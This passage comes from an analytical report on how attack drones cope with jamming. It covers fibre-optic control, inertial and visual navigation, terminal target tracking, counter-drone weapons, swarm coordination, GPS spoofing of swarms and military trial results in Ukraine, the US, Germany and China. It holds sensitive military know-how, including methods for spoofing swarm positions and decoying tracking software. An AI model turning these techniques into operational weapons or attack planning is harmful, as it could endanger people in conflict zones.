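Fibre-optic cables would protect a swarm's messages from radio jamming. If every drone has a cable to the same ground station, a computer there can pass messages between them. But a single strike on the station would cut off the whole group.

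The cables also restrict how the group can move, because a drone that takes over a lost neighbour's task may have to fly across other cables and risk a tangle. A hundred drones with 20 km each need 2,000 km of fibre, which costs $40,000 at $20 per kilometre, and the drones can't wind it back in. Cable therefore suits a few drones on separate paths much better than a large group that keeps rearranging itself.

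### Why crews still choose cable

Crews have not switched to autonomy as soon as they could, despite fibre's many drawbacks. The strongest evidence is *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), which reported on 9 September that fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Most of the price rise had already happened by then.

The 70% figure covers only one service, and it probably comes from the Guard itself, since it appeared with the video of an interview that Pivnenko gave to LB.ua. LB.ua's *Олександр Півненко* (2026) describes the Guard's two leading corps, which hold sectors in the Kharkiv and Donetsk regions, as successful in the drone war, so they may not be typical of the army. The figure is also a share of drones, not hits, and some of those drones may have guidance software on board. In May, Zhluktenko had said that cable was still in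 use but "not as much as it used to be".

The demand for fibre-optic drones is still hard to reconcile with the idea that autonomy already does the same job without the drawbacks. The supply system does not seem to be forcing these drones on soldiers, either. In January the state was meeting at most about a third of one Khartiia unit's demand for them, and the rest came through a subsidised marketplace, the unit's budget or soldiers' own money. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that autonomy *can* avoid the downsides of wires, which leaves room for better software later but would be wrong as a description of what most of the Guard's crews relied on in 2026.

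A commentary from the University of Georgia, *Fiber-optic drones show profound limits of ‘cutting-edge’ weapons*, argues that the turn to cable casts doubt on plans for AI-driven weapons, since these rely on secure communications with human commanders. This is a fair objection to autonomous systems that need a constant link, but a weaker one to terminal guidance, which is designed to work after the link is lost.

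A fibre-optic cable lets the pilot watch the target until impact, whereas with terminal guidance alone the pilot may see nothing after locking on. A pilot who notices at 50 metres that a truck is a decoy, or that a civilian car has pulled in front of it, can steer away, which matters morally as well as tactically. The pilot can also aim for a weak spot, such as an open hatch, or search a tree line that the software has never seen.

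Ukrainian units increasingly use fibre-optic drones for ambushes, landing them beside a road to wait for a vehicle, according to 24 Kanal's *Україна знайшла нове застосування для дронів на оптоволокні* (2026), which cites Business Insider. Russian crews use the Prince Vandal in the same way. A radio drone on the ground is usually below its operator's radio horizon, and its transmissions drain the battery and can give it away. An autonomous drone could wait without transmitting, but its software would have to decide which vehicle to attack, because nobody could see the road. With a fibre-optic cable, a person can make that choice from 20 km away.

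### Combining fibre, radio and onboard guidance

Drone makers can combine fibre-optic control with autonomy. Azhnyuk describes fibre as a communication module that a maker can swap for an analogue or digital radio, and his autonomy modules work with any of the three. The obvious combination is a cable for most of the flight and terminal guidance for the final approach. If the cable snaps 300 metres from the target after the pilot has locked on, the software can finish the attack. A radio could also serve as a backup, silent until the cable breaks, but it would then be as easy to jam as any other.

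Software can also let one pilot control several drones. A Russian arms-industry source claimed to a state news agency that new AI lets an operator switch between FPV drones while the others cruise by themselves, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. The source gave no results. The method would work over cable as well as radio, and a person would still control each drone during its attack.

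Russia is also fitting fibre-optic cables to other aircraft. In September 2025 it first showed strikes in the Kherson area by fibre-controlled Molniyas, which are cheap fixed-wing drones. By November 2026, Ukrinform's *Росіяни застосовують «Молнії» з керуванням через оптоволокно на різних ділянках фронту* (2026) reported their use on several parts of the front.

Hybrid designs still leave open what a drone should do if the cable breaks before anyone has picked a target. It can crash, switch to a radio that the enemy may be jamming, or let its software choose what to attack. A cable makes losing contact at that stage less common, but among cabled drones the risk is highest for those flying at the end of 30 km of fibre.

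## Tests of drones that navigate and aim without outside signals

When its control cable snaps or a jammer blocks its radio, a drone must rely on its own sensors and software to work out where it is, get close enough to see the target and keep it in view until impact. Researchers have tested navigation and aiming separately. Armed forces have tested whole weapons, with much less consistent results.

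### Keeping track of position

An inertial sensor contains accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes, which measure turning. Software adds up the accelerations to get the drone's speed, then adds up the speeds to get its distance from the launch point. Any error in the sensor accumulates in the same way. If an accelerometer is wrong by a constant amount *a*, the position after *t* seconds is wrong by

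error = ½ × *a* × *t*²

If a drone's accelerometer has a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, its estimated position is wrong by 18 metres after one minute. A drone that flies 30 km at 30 metres a second takes about 17 minutes, and by then the error is 5 km.

A camera can correct most of this error. Software picks out distinctive points on the ground, such as the corner of a roof, and tracks them across overlapping images to work out how the camera moved. This method, called visual odometry, needs no map, as *ROVO* (2026) explains. A single camera can't measure scale, because a short move over nearby ground produces the same pictures as a long move over distant ground. In visual-inertial odometry, the inertial sensor supplies the scale and the camera limits the inertial error.

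Its error still grows, because the software measures each step from the end of the last one. Researchers usually state this drift as the final position error divided by the distance flown, so

error = drift rate × distance

A drift of 1% of the distance flown gives an error of 300 metres after 30 km, or 5 km after a 500 km flight by a Shahed-type drone. A constant heading error of one degree would give a larger error, about 520 metres after 30 km.

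A navigation error of 300 metres can prevent terminal guidance from starting. At a distance of 500 metres, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 580 metres wide, so a target 300 metres to one side is just outside its view. The drone then has to search, and if it has no link to an operator, its software must determine whether the truck it finds is the right one.

Map matching removes the accumulated error. The drone carries satellite images or a height map of the area, and its software compares the ground below with the part of the map where the drone should be. The software tries many small offsets and takes the best fit as the true position. If the drone gets a good match every 5 km, a drift of 1% adds about 50 metres of error between matches.

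*NGPS* (2026) describes a system that gets a position from satellite images once or twice a second and fills the gaps with odometry and inertial readings. It suits drones flying at 60 to 150 metres or more, where the ground looks much as it does in a satellite picture. Drones at that height are easier for radars and gunners to see.

The ground may no longer look like the map. *SASGeo* (2026) lists season, light and the age of the map among the causes, and a front line after a year of shelling could be an extreme case. A false match is worse than no match because it can replace a small error with a large one. *SASGeo* therefore proposes software that can reject doubtful matches, but the evidence for it so far comes from synthetic data.

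### Two sets of flight experiments

In *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*, Werner, Čapek and colleagues (2025) tested map matching close to the ground during a contest run by SPRIN-D, Germany's agency for disruptive innovation, on an airbase in Bavaria. The task was to fly a 9 km course without satellite navigation, stay below 25 metres, find red flags and avoid trees, buildings and curtains of water from a fire engine. The organisers handed out a paper map half an hour before the start and banned scouting flights.

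The team's drone scanned its surroundings with a laser and built a height map of the nearest 30 to 60 metres. Software then compared the edges of tall objects, such as trees and buildings, with public elevation data. The table gives the results of two practice flights and six contest flights. It reports root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Distance flown | Terrain | Error, odometry alone | Error with map matching | Why the flight ended |
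|---|---|---|---|---|
| 830 m (practice) | Forest and open field | 8 m | 5 m | Completed |
| 495 m (practice) | Forest and open field | 36 m | 13 m | Completed |
| 939 m | Built-up | 31 m | 10 m | Completed |
| 1,023 m | Built-up | 27 m | 6 m | Software fault |
| 872 m | Built-up and open field | 14 m | 11 m | Low battery |
| 1,256 m | Forest | 53 m | 7 m | Hardware fault |
| 1,371 m | Forest | 8 m | 9 m | Low battery |
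| 939 m | Built-up and open field | 9 m | 11 m | Low battery |

In the second practice flight, the team deliberately set the drone's starting position 32 metres off, and map matching cut the error to about 4 metres by the end. Odometry alone was off by 8 metres on one forest flight and 53 metres on another of similar length with the same drone, so an average drift rate hides how much the error varies. Map matching made the last two results slightly worse, but the difference means little because the team had to reconstruct the true path at the contest by hand, to within about 5 metres.

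The drone never covered more than 1.4 km of the 9 km course, and it averaged less than 2 metres a second, about walking pace. Only three of the nine teams flew more than 100 metres autonomously, and the two besides Werner's drifted too far to reach more than two flags. Some teams had tried to match satellite images, a method that proved highly unreliable at that height.

Stone, Petersen and Peterson (2026), in *Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight*, flew a quadcopter at up to 30 metres a second without a map, using a thermal camera, which works in the dark and through smoke. Drift stayed below 2% of the distance flown over flights of a kilometre or more, and averaged 1.27% when the team replayed sensor recordings from five fast flights. If that rate held over 30 km, a much longer distance than they tested, the drone would end up about 380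 metres off.

Much of that accuracy depended on correcting the barometer's altitude readings. Air rushing past the drone threw off these readings by more than 15 metres, and without a model of this effect the average drift was 3.2%. The thermal camera also stops for up to a second at a time to recalibrate, and at full speed the drone covers 30 metres in one second. Rain, snow and wet ground weaken the heat contrast that the camera needs.

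Neither team tested its software against a jammer. The software did not use satellite signals, and Stone and colleagues used GPS only to measure its error. This is a fair test for a drone with no satellite receiver, but it does not show whether a drone that keeps its receiver would notice a false signal and stop relying on it.

Odometry also fails where the camera has nothing to track. In *Not Losing Your Way*, D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026) had an inspection drone in plain or repetitive surroundings drop markers or mark the walls to give its camera something to follow. This cut the position error in a corridor by about 35%. An attack drone crossing snow or a bare field at 100 km an hour cannot do this.

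### Following a target in the image

Terminal guidance doesn't require the drone's location. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) explain how consumer drones follow a person, and an attack drone can use the same basic method. When the operator selects an object, the software stores a picture of it. It then searches each new image for the areas most like that picture, puts a box around each and gives each a confidence score. The software takes the highest-scoring box as the target's new position, and the drone turns to keep it in the middle of the image.

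A camera drone following a person keeps the tracking box around them the same size in the picture, which holds its distance. An attack drone would let the box grow until impact. Because the drone steers only by where the target appears in the picture, earlier navigation drift no longer matters and the drone can follow a moving target.

The HX-2 is an attack drone made by the German company Helsing. Its software proposes a target, and the drone attacks by itself once the pilot has confirmed it, a Ukrainian commander with the call sign Black told DW for *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). On the day DW's reporter watched, cloud made navigation so difficult that Black's crew had to abort. The crew hit a truck on a later flight, in better weather.

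### Military trials

In June 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit came close to testing the claim about jamming directly. Over four days in Alaska, it tried long-range attack drones from two American companies, AV and Dragoon, while jamming their signals. AV's drone had a navigation system that did not depend on satellites, but C4ISRNET (2025) reported that in one scenario it repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and finally crashed into a hill. Dragoon's drone flew past its target, hit the ground and burned.

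Both drones were getting closer to their targets by the end, but neither did well under electronic warfare, and C4ISRNET reported no hit counts. Trent Emeneker, who leads several of the unit's autonomy projects, said it was too early to separate the effects of jamming from those of software faults. The trial is therefore poor evidence that autonomy cannot overcome jamming, but it shows that removing the need for satellites doesn't by itself make a drone hit its target.

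The start-up Stark took four of its Virtus drones to a British Army exercise in Kenya in October 2025, launched two and missed with both, according to Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*. The crews worked in 35-degree heat and torrential rain. The Jerusalem Post reported that Virtus had also failed twice in a German army trial days earlier, and that one drone had veered off course and its battery had caught fire.

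By December, however, the head of the German armed forces, General Carsten Breuer, was reporting that Virtus and the HX-2 had shown a probability above 90% of destroying their targets in recent trials, according to DroneXL (2025). If Virtus had already had a 90% chance of hitting with each shot in the autumn, the chance of four misses in a row would have been one in 10,000. Either the drone or the test conditions must have changed a great deal within weeks.

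The US Army used 17 of Helsing's HX-2 drones at an exercise in Lithuania in May 2026, with 15 successful engagements and two near misses, according to Axios figures that United24 Media repeated. With so few shots, the true hit rate in those conditions could be from about 66% to 97%. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said users had told him the drone could fly under jamming, which is weaker evidence than a hit rate measured with the jammers on. In the field in Ukraine, Helsing's drones reportedly hit only five of 14 targets.

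Software that finds and attacks targets without human confirmation is also still in development. In July 2026 the US Army tested Bumblebee interceptors, which are meant to detect small enemy drones and ram them unaided. Operators and officials said the software needed more work before production, according to Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do*.

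### Defences that do not attack a link

A defender who can't cut a drone's signals can still attack its circuits, its camera or the software that interprets the picture. High-power microwave weapons send out radio energy strong enough to disrupt or damage the drone's electronics. They work whether or not the drone is receiving a signal, so controlling it by cable or making it autonomous doesn't protect it.

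In a trial in Wales, British soldiers used a radio-wave weapon to bring down two groups of drones in a single engagement. They stopped more than 100 drones across all the trials, according to *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms* by DE&S, which buys equipment for the British armed forces. In August 2025, the American company Epirus disabled 49 quadcopters at once in Indiana in front of an Axios reporter (*Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds*, 2025). Epirus (2025) reported disabling all 61 drones flown that day. In December 2025, the same weapon stopped a fibre-optic drone at a US government test site, according to Epirus (2026).

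Epirus sells its weapon and reported these results itself, from events arranged to show the weapon off. The British weapon reaches only up to 1 km, which a Shahed-type drone crosses in less than half a minute. A defender would need many such weapons to cover as large an area as one satellite-navigation jammer. Drone makers could also add metal shielding, which would add some weight.

Bright light can disrupt camera-based recognition. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a test in which a laser from an ordinary rangefinder shone into a car-type camera 10 metres away. The recognition software missed a real stop sign and labelled a building as a train. It detected the sign again when the camera switched to high-dynamic-range imaging, which copes better with very bright and very dark areas in the same picture.

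That remedy has a weakness too. In *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026), pulsed light from 3 metres away put a dark band across the picture from a parked car's high-dynamic-range camera, making objects harder to distinguish. Both tests used stationary cameras at very short range. Keeping a beam on the lens of a diving drone would be much harder, although a drone flying straight at the defender would keep its lens pointed towards them.

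The simplest way to deceive the software is to show it the wrong object. Black said the HX-2 cannot tell whether a target has already been destroyed, so a burnt-out truck can serve as a free decoy unless a pilot still has a video link and refuses to confirm it as a target.

Xie and colleagues showed that a printed image can also mislead the software. When a person being followed by a drone opened a patterned umbrella in front of it, the software locked on to a small part of the pattern instead of the whole person. The box marking the target shrank, the software registered this as the person moving away, and the drone flew closer. In ten flights with each of three consumer drones, the DJI Neo came within half a metre six times and the HoverAir eight times. The more advanced DJI Mini 4 Pro never came that close, but it came within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, six times.

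Only one of the team's patterns worked on the commercial drones, and the flights began no more than 12 metres from the person. Drawing a drone closer also does not protect against one designed to hit its target. However, a pattern on cloth did move the point the software was following, and a defender might use the same weakness to divert an attack drone to something worthless.

Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026), in *Banshee*, used sound to disturb the mount that steadies a drone's camera. In 95.5% of real-world trials, the tracking software switched to another object or lost the target. The most reliable version of this method requires attaching a device to the drone beforehand, so it would be of little use to a soldier under attack.

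Autonomy protects a drone against jamming, and against satellite spoofing if the drone stops using satellites entirely. It doesn't protect against every form of electronic warfare, which also includes attacking a drone's electronics with microwaves or lasers. An autonomous drone's circuits are as exposed as before, and it depends more on its camera. The tests are still consistent with Schwartz and Horowitz's modest claim.

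### Testing against an opponent who adapts

In a controlled test, researchers can isolate a cause, as Werner and colleagues did by comparing odometry with and without the map on the same flights. Researchers can also count the misses, which strike videos leave out. But they set the jammers, targets and weather in advance, while an enemy adapts after seeing what works.

The claim that a drone "works under jamming" also has no fixed meaning. Sharifi and colleagues found no standard benchmark for how well small drones resist jamming, and the studies they surveyed used different jammers, assumptions and measures. Two drones with the same published hit rate may therefore have faced very different amounts of noise. Adaptive jammers will make old results even less useful.

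Helsing told DW that it was still adapting the HX-2 to the enemy's constantly changing electronic warfare, and that the drone had not flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment. Resilience Media reports that Anduril had early trouble with electronic warfare in Ukraine and recovered with the Altius. Alex Kinash of the technology company Vermeer told a conference that no equipment works when it first arrives at the front, because the technology there changes so fast, but that it is quickly adapted in battle. A trial therefore tests one version of a drone against one set of countermeasures, and even a six-month-old result, good or bad, may describe a version no longer in use.

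## Tests of swarms under jamming and spoofing

A lone drone that navigates by camera and follows its target in the image can finish an attack without a radio. A group that divides up targets or flies in formation also needs to know where its members are and what they are doing. According to *Detecting Stealthy Jamming Attacks in UAV Networks* (2026), drones in a swarm exchange position, control and sensor data over wireless links that are open to outside interference. A swarm's resistance to jamming therefore depends on how much its members need to communicate, as well as on how autonomous each drone is.

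### Many links, most of them short

A group of *n* drones has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could exchange messages, or 6 pairs for four drones and 4,950 for a hundred. Designers usually link each drone to only a few neighbours, which relay its messages to the others. If ten drones fly in a line and each of the nine links between neighbours works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a message gets from one end to the other only 63% of the time. Backing up each link with a second, equally reliable and independent one would raise that to about 98%.

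A jammer disrupts neighbouring links together, which can cause what engineers call a common-mode failure, where one fault makes many machines fail in the same way at the same time. Lourenço and Grilo (2025), in *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior*, warn that one broken link can lead to a loss of communication across the whole swarm, causing disorder or collisions. If a drone turns at 20 metres a second while its messages are not getting through, its neighbours' estimate of its position can be off by about 20 metres after one second, as much as the minimum spacing in the paper's simulation.

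Drones flying close together in a swarm also interfere with each other because they share the same frequencies. Yang and colleagues point out that this interference is hard to tell from an enemy's jamming. Signal strength within the swarm changes as the drones move, so a careful jammer can hide within the normal variation.

On the other hand, the links in a tight swarm are short, which makes them harder to jam. If drones send only 0.1 watts to neighbours 50 metres away, and the 10-watt jammer from the earlier examples is 1 km off, the free-space formula gives jamming noise only a quarter as strong as the neighbour's signal. The same jammer's noise was 1,000 times stronger than the distant pilot's commands. If the receivers tolerate noise 100 times stronger than the signal (20 dB), the jammer has to come within about 50 metres to break a link. A 1,000-watt jammer could do it from 500 metres.

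A swarm can therefore lose contact with its operator long before its drones lose contact with each other. This depends on spacing, since drones 500 metres apart would lose contact at ten times the distance. But flying close together lets one microwave weapon hit more drones at once and leaves them less room to avoid collisions.

### Central control, shared networks and watching the neighbours

In a centrally controlled swarm, a computer or operator sends every drone its task. In a shared network, the drones exchange information and each works out its own task. In the third arrangement, the drones send nothing and react only to what they see of their neighbours. Each arrangement in the table requires more autonomy from the individual drone than the one above it.

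| Method | What each drone needs | Effect of jamming | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | A link to the centre, direct or relayed | Drones that lose the link get no new tasks, and loss of the centre stops everyone | A single point of failure |
| Shared radio network | Links to a few neighbours | Messages take another route, or the group splits into parts | Radio traffic that grows with the group |
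| Watching neighbours | Sensors with a clear view of nearby drones | None on coordination | No way to share plans or distant sightings |

Engineers can strengthen a shared network by using high-flying, long-endurance drones as relays. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026) rates this as more robust than a network of peers, but notes that losing a relay can split a swarm in two. One study it reviews trained drones under simulated jamming and reported a mission success rate 40% higher than with traditional protocols.

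According to the same review, swarms without communication are inherently immune to jamming but coordinate less efficiently. As a rough illustration, if ten drones each pick one of ten trucks at random, without knowing what the others have picked, they will attack only 6.5 different trucks on average. Drones that can exchange even a short message could cover all ten. Commanders could instead assign the trucks before launch, but that only works if the trucks are still there when the drones arrive.

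These methods can be combined. Drones might use their network while it works, then follow a plan or watch their neighbours when the messages stop. The fallback has to be good enough to prevent collisions, so experiments without any communication are worth a close look.

### Guarding a vehicle without exchanging a message

*Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of drones designed to circle a moving ground vehicle and ram any hostile drone that comes too close. The drones have no satellite positioning or map, and they cannot communicate with each other or with the vehicle.

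Each drone needs to measure the distance and direction to the vehicle, to the drone ahead of it in the circle and to the drone behind. It works out the gap to each neighbour from the angle between two lines, one from the vehicle to itself and the other from the vehicle to that neighbour. Because sensors are noisy, a Kalman filter, software that blends a prediction with each new measurement, smooths the result. The filter predicts 100 times a second that the gaps are unchanged and corrects that prediction ten times a second.

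The drone then sets the speed at which it goes round the circle:

turning rate = base rate + *k* × (1/gap behind − 1/gap ahead)

The constant *k* sets how strongly the drone reacts, and the gaps are in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). Three evenly spaced drones have gaps of 120 degrees, so the bracket is zero and they all fly at the base rate. If a drone has a gap of 90 degrees ahead and 150 behind, the bracket is negative. With the team's *k* of 2.1, the drone slows by about 31 degrees a second until the gaps even out.

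Two further rules keep the circle around a moving vehicle. The base rate makes the drones fly 10% faster than the vehicle, so they can circle it while keeping up. The circle also bulges forward in the direction of travel to make up for delays in the drones' estimates. No drone needs to know how many others there are. If one disappears, its neighbours see a wider gap and spread out to fill it, as the team had proved mathematically in earlier work.

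When a hostile drone comes within 3.5 metres, the defenders leave the vehicle and form a circle around the intruder. If the intruder gets within 1 metre of the vehicle, they shrink the circle until they hit the intruder.

The team tested this with real aircraft, using three tiny quadcopters to defend a wheeled robot and a fourth as the attacker. The defenders estimated the robot's position to within about 3.5 cm and stayed at least half a metre apart, although the angles between them varied from 60 to 180 degrees. When the attacker crossed the inner limit after about 44 seconds, the defenders closed in on it in a circle. To protect the hardware, the drones stopped and landed when the circle's radius reached 2 cm.

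The coordination rule did well, but the test was easy in other ways. The quadcopters were too small to carry sensors, so a motion-capture system in the test area measured the distances between them, and the team added artificial noise. The measurements were as complete as if the drones could see in all directions with nothing in the way, and the drones received noise-free positions while moving from the robot to the attacker. The robot's top speed was 0.36 metres a second, about a quarter of walking pace. There was no jammer, though the drones in this design send no messages for one to block. It is still unclear whether a camera or radar on a small drone can supply such measurements at 30 metres a second, in smoke or at night. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) addresses a related problem with laser scanners and software that learns by trial and error.

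### Pointing the antennas away from the noise

Other engineers keep the messages between drones and try to protect them. Lourenço and Grilo gave each drone a null-steering antenna to cancel the jammer's signal, then used software to search for the positions in which the drones could best receive each other's signals. Their methods included a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many trial solutions and recombines them, and reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score.

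All of this took place in a two-dimensional simulation with four drones and one jammer. Under the strictest rule, which forbade collisions at any moment, the links reached these average speeds:

| How the software chose positions | Average link | Weakest link | Runs with collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 5.9 kilobits a second | 2.6 kilobits a second | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.9 kilobits a second | 1.2 kilobits a second | 0% |
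| At random | 0.9 kilobits a second | 0.2 kilobits a second | 86% |

These theoretical limits are low. A link of 1.2 kilobits a second is enough for a few short position updates each second but not for video. The genetic algorithm found better positions but was slower than the trained software, which could react in real time. Two other programs that had only learned to copy the genetic algorithm's answers had collisions in 25% and 95% of cases.

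Collisions matter here because a drone receives a neighbour's signal best right beside it. The reinforcement-learning software reached 21 megabits a second when the simulation let drones occupy the same spot, but only about 5 kilobits a second, some 4,000 times less, when they had to end each movement apart.

The simulated jammer had a power of 100 dBm, or 10 megawatts, which is a million times that of the 10-watt jammer in the examples above and far more than a lorry-mounted jammer could produce. The test was much easier in other respects, because the drones knew where the jammer was, there was only one, and it did not react to them. An enemy could use more jammers than each antenna can cancel. The study is reasonable evidence that clever positioning helps, but it doesn't give a range at which a real swarm could keep communicating.

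### One false position, several wrecked drones

Spoofing one drone's satellite navigation can make other drones in its swarm crash as they react to the misplaced drone. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) simulated such attacks in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, shifting one drone's estimate of its position by 5 or 10 metres. Many defences for single drones ignore errors that small because satellite navigation is often that far off anyway.

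In one example, five drones are flying past an obstacle when one receives a false signal and drifts to one side. A neighbouring drone was about to pass the obstacle safely, but its software tries to hold the formation, so it turns towards the drifting drone and hits the obstacle. The drone that received the false signal flies on undamaged, which makes the cause hard to find afterwards.

The team built a tool that searches for such weaknesses before a mission, and ran it on two widely used rules for flying in formation. The table gives the share of 100 simulated missions in which the tool found a way to cause a collision or a similar failure.

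| Swarm and position error | Vicsek rule | Olfati-Saber rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 drones, 5 m | 28% | 61% |
| 5 drones, 10 m | 49% | 75% |
| 15 drones, 5 m | 83% | 97% |
| 15 drones, 10 m | 94% | 100% |

Larger swarms did worse because they were denser. The Vicsek rule prioritizes holding formation over avoiding obstacles, so drones flew into the obstacle. The Olfati-Saber rule prioritizes avoiding obstacles over holding formation, so some drones stopped in front of the obstacle and others ran into them.

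These percentages are not the odds that an attack in the field would succeed, because the tool could try repeatedly and the imagined attacker knew the swarm's route, the obstacle's position and the formation rule, and could deceive exactly one drone. Even so, distributing the decisions does not remove the weakness, which is in software that each drone runs for itself, without a central computer. Drones that watch their neighbours would be immune to false position reports, but they could still follow a deceived neighbour that had drifted off course.

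Plain jamming of satellite signals can also bring down a group of drones. Yao and colleagues cite a 2018 light show in Hong Kong where 46 drones crashed. Show drones usually fly routes fixed in advance, so this was many drones failing at once rather than a breakdown of coordination.

### Moving the whole formation at once

A swarm can detect a crude false signal more easily than a lone drone can. If one transmitter deceives every member, they all calculate nearly the same position. Drones that also measure their real distances from each other can detect the mismatch immediately.

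A more sophisticated attack called GNSS-WASP, published by security researchers in 2025, removes that clue. It shifts every drone's calculated position by almost the same amount, so the formation looks intact while the whole group flies to the wrong place. In experiments, the apparent distance between two receivers about 10 metres apart changed by no more than 1 metre on average.

Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, looked for a trace that such an attack cannot avoid. Real satellites are so far away that their signals arrive as practically flat waves. The waves from a source 5 km away are curved, and they reach the edge of the formation slightly late. The extra path for a drone at distance *q* from the centre is

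extra path = *q*² ÷ (2 × distance to the source)

This comes to 20 cm for a drone 45 metres from the centre. The attacker can delay a signal for the whole swarm but not for the drones at the edge alone. The drones can search for the curve by pooling their measurements.

Park and Yoo simulated 16 drones in a formation 90 metres wide, with false satellite signals sent from 5 km away, and counted how often the swarm detected them within 10 seconds. The simulations covered two times of day, when the satellites were in different positions.

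| Flight and receiver | Windows with detection |
|---|---|
| Straight flight | 13–60% |
| Formation turning 5 degrees a second, ordinary receiver | 47–86% |
| Formation turning 5 degrees a second, precise receiver | 100% |
| Earlier check that compares distances between drones, any of these flights | at most 5% |

The test is set to give a false alarm in about one window in 500, and it can also run continuously. In a simulation where the false position drifted away at only 1 metre a second, the swarm raised the alarm within a minute at least 96% of the time. With a turn and a precise receiver, it took 1.5 seconds. A wider swarm can detect a source from much farther away, because the trace grows with the square of the swarm's width. In straight flight, a swarm 300 metres across had an even chance of detecting a source 42 to 65 km away, compared with 3.4 to 5.6 km for one 90 metres across.

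The method's weak point is receiver noise. The simulations assumed that errors change at random from one second to the next, but in real receivers they can persist. When Park and Yoo allowed for persistent errors, the detection rate in straight flight fell to between 0 and 12%, and only turning restored it. They have not yet tried the method on real receivers. It also detects false positions without finding the true ones, so the drones would still have to navigate by camera or turn back.

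The method also depends on the links between the drones. Each drone has to send the others a few hundred bytes a second and measure its distance from them by radio, and Park and Yoo assume that the attacker does not interfere with this traffic. An enemy who jammed the links while spoofing the satellite signals would remove the check when the swarm needs it. Drones that no longer use satellite signals avoid this problem, whether they fly in a swarm or alone.

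### Military trials, from Perdix to Atlas

Armed forces have flown swarms for a decade, mostly to show how many drones can work together. In October 2016, three US Navy jets released 103 small drones named Perdix over California, and the drones adjusted to one another without a leader. In 2017, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a programme called OFFSET to let a small infantry unit direct up to 250 flying and ground robots in a city. At the last field exercise, in November 2021, one operator managed 130 real robots and 30 simulated ones.

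Another DARPA programme, CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), was much more relevant to jamming. In trials in Arizona, up to six real aircraft flew with as many as 24 simulated ones in 2018 and 14 in 2019. Commanders supervised the aircraft while the communication links worked, and when the links failed, the aircraft kept pursuing their assigned objectives. US policy on autonomous weapons allows this arrangement, in which people make the choices beforehand and the aircraft then act autonomously. However, the trials used few real aircraft, and each was far larger and more expensive than an FPV drone.

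The largest military swarm test publicised since the start of 2025 appears to be Chinese. NDTV reported that in January 2026 state television showed one soldier directing more than 200 fixed-wing drones in a test by the National University of Defence Technology. The drones took off from several vehicles at once and could negotiate over their links to switch between scouting, acting as decoys and attacking. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, said the drones had been exposed to electromagnetic interference and could still plan their own routes and search an area together.

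DroneXL (2026) gave good reasons for caution. State television selects what it shows, and the test probably took place in clear weather over mapped ground with nobody shooting back. The soldier set goals and watched a screen, and could not have flown 200 drones by hand if the software had failed. Readers would need to know the jammer's power and distance, and how many drones stayed on task, to judge the claim about jamming. DroneXL was equally doubtful in June about a Chinese paper on swarms that hunt through jamming, though its comment (2026) took the aim seriously.

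In March 2026, Chinese television showed Atlas, a drone swarm system made by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). According to EurAsian Times (2026), each launch vehicle carries 48 fixed-wing drones, and one command vehicle can control 96. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* reports that the drones make their own decisions and share information in real time, so they normally depend on radio links.

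CETC's engineers say the drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal". Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, finds this somewhat more credible because Chinese civilian firms have made similar claims about autonomous control. Those claims are weak support, since the firms also have a commercial interest in making them.

Western armies have shown less. DroneXL reports that several systems chosen for Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy autonomous drones in large numbers, failed in testing, and that the Pentagon still has no reliable software for running drones from different makers as one fleet. A Chinese test in which one institution controls every part avoids this problem. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports that the French company Thales began flight trials in 2026 of SwarmMaster, which is meant to let one operator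 control a group of drones. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) describes a live-fire demonstration in November that combined coordinated drone strikes with ground robots and existing missiles.

CETC has since given a more modest account of its progress. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, summarises an article in which the company said that swarms of identical drones can recover from losses, broken communications and interference. The company described the resilience of mixed swarms, made up of different types of vehicle, as an unsolved problem when an enemy blocks signals. It also named jamming resistance as a research priority and said that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat.

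## The combat record in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has exposed far more drones to jamming than any trial has. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an interview study for the Australian Army, Molloy puts Ukraine's use at more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. But combat is a poor test of new equipment, because commanders choose which crews get it and which targets they attack with it. The most frequently quoted success rates come from interviews.

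### Where the success rates come from

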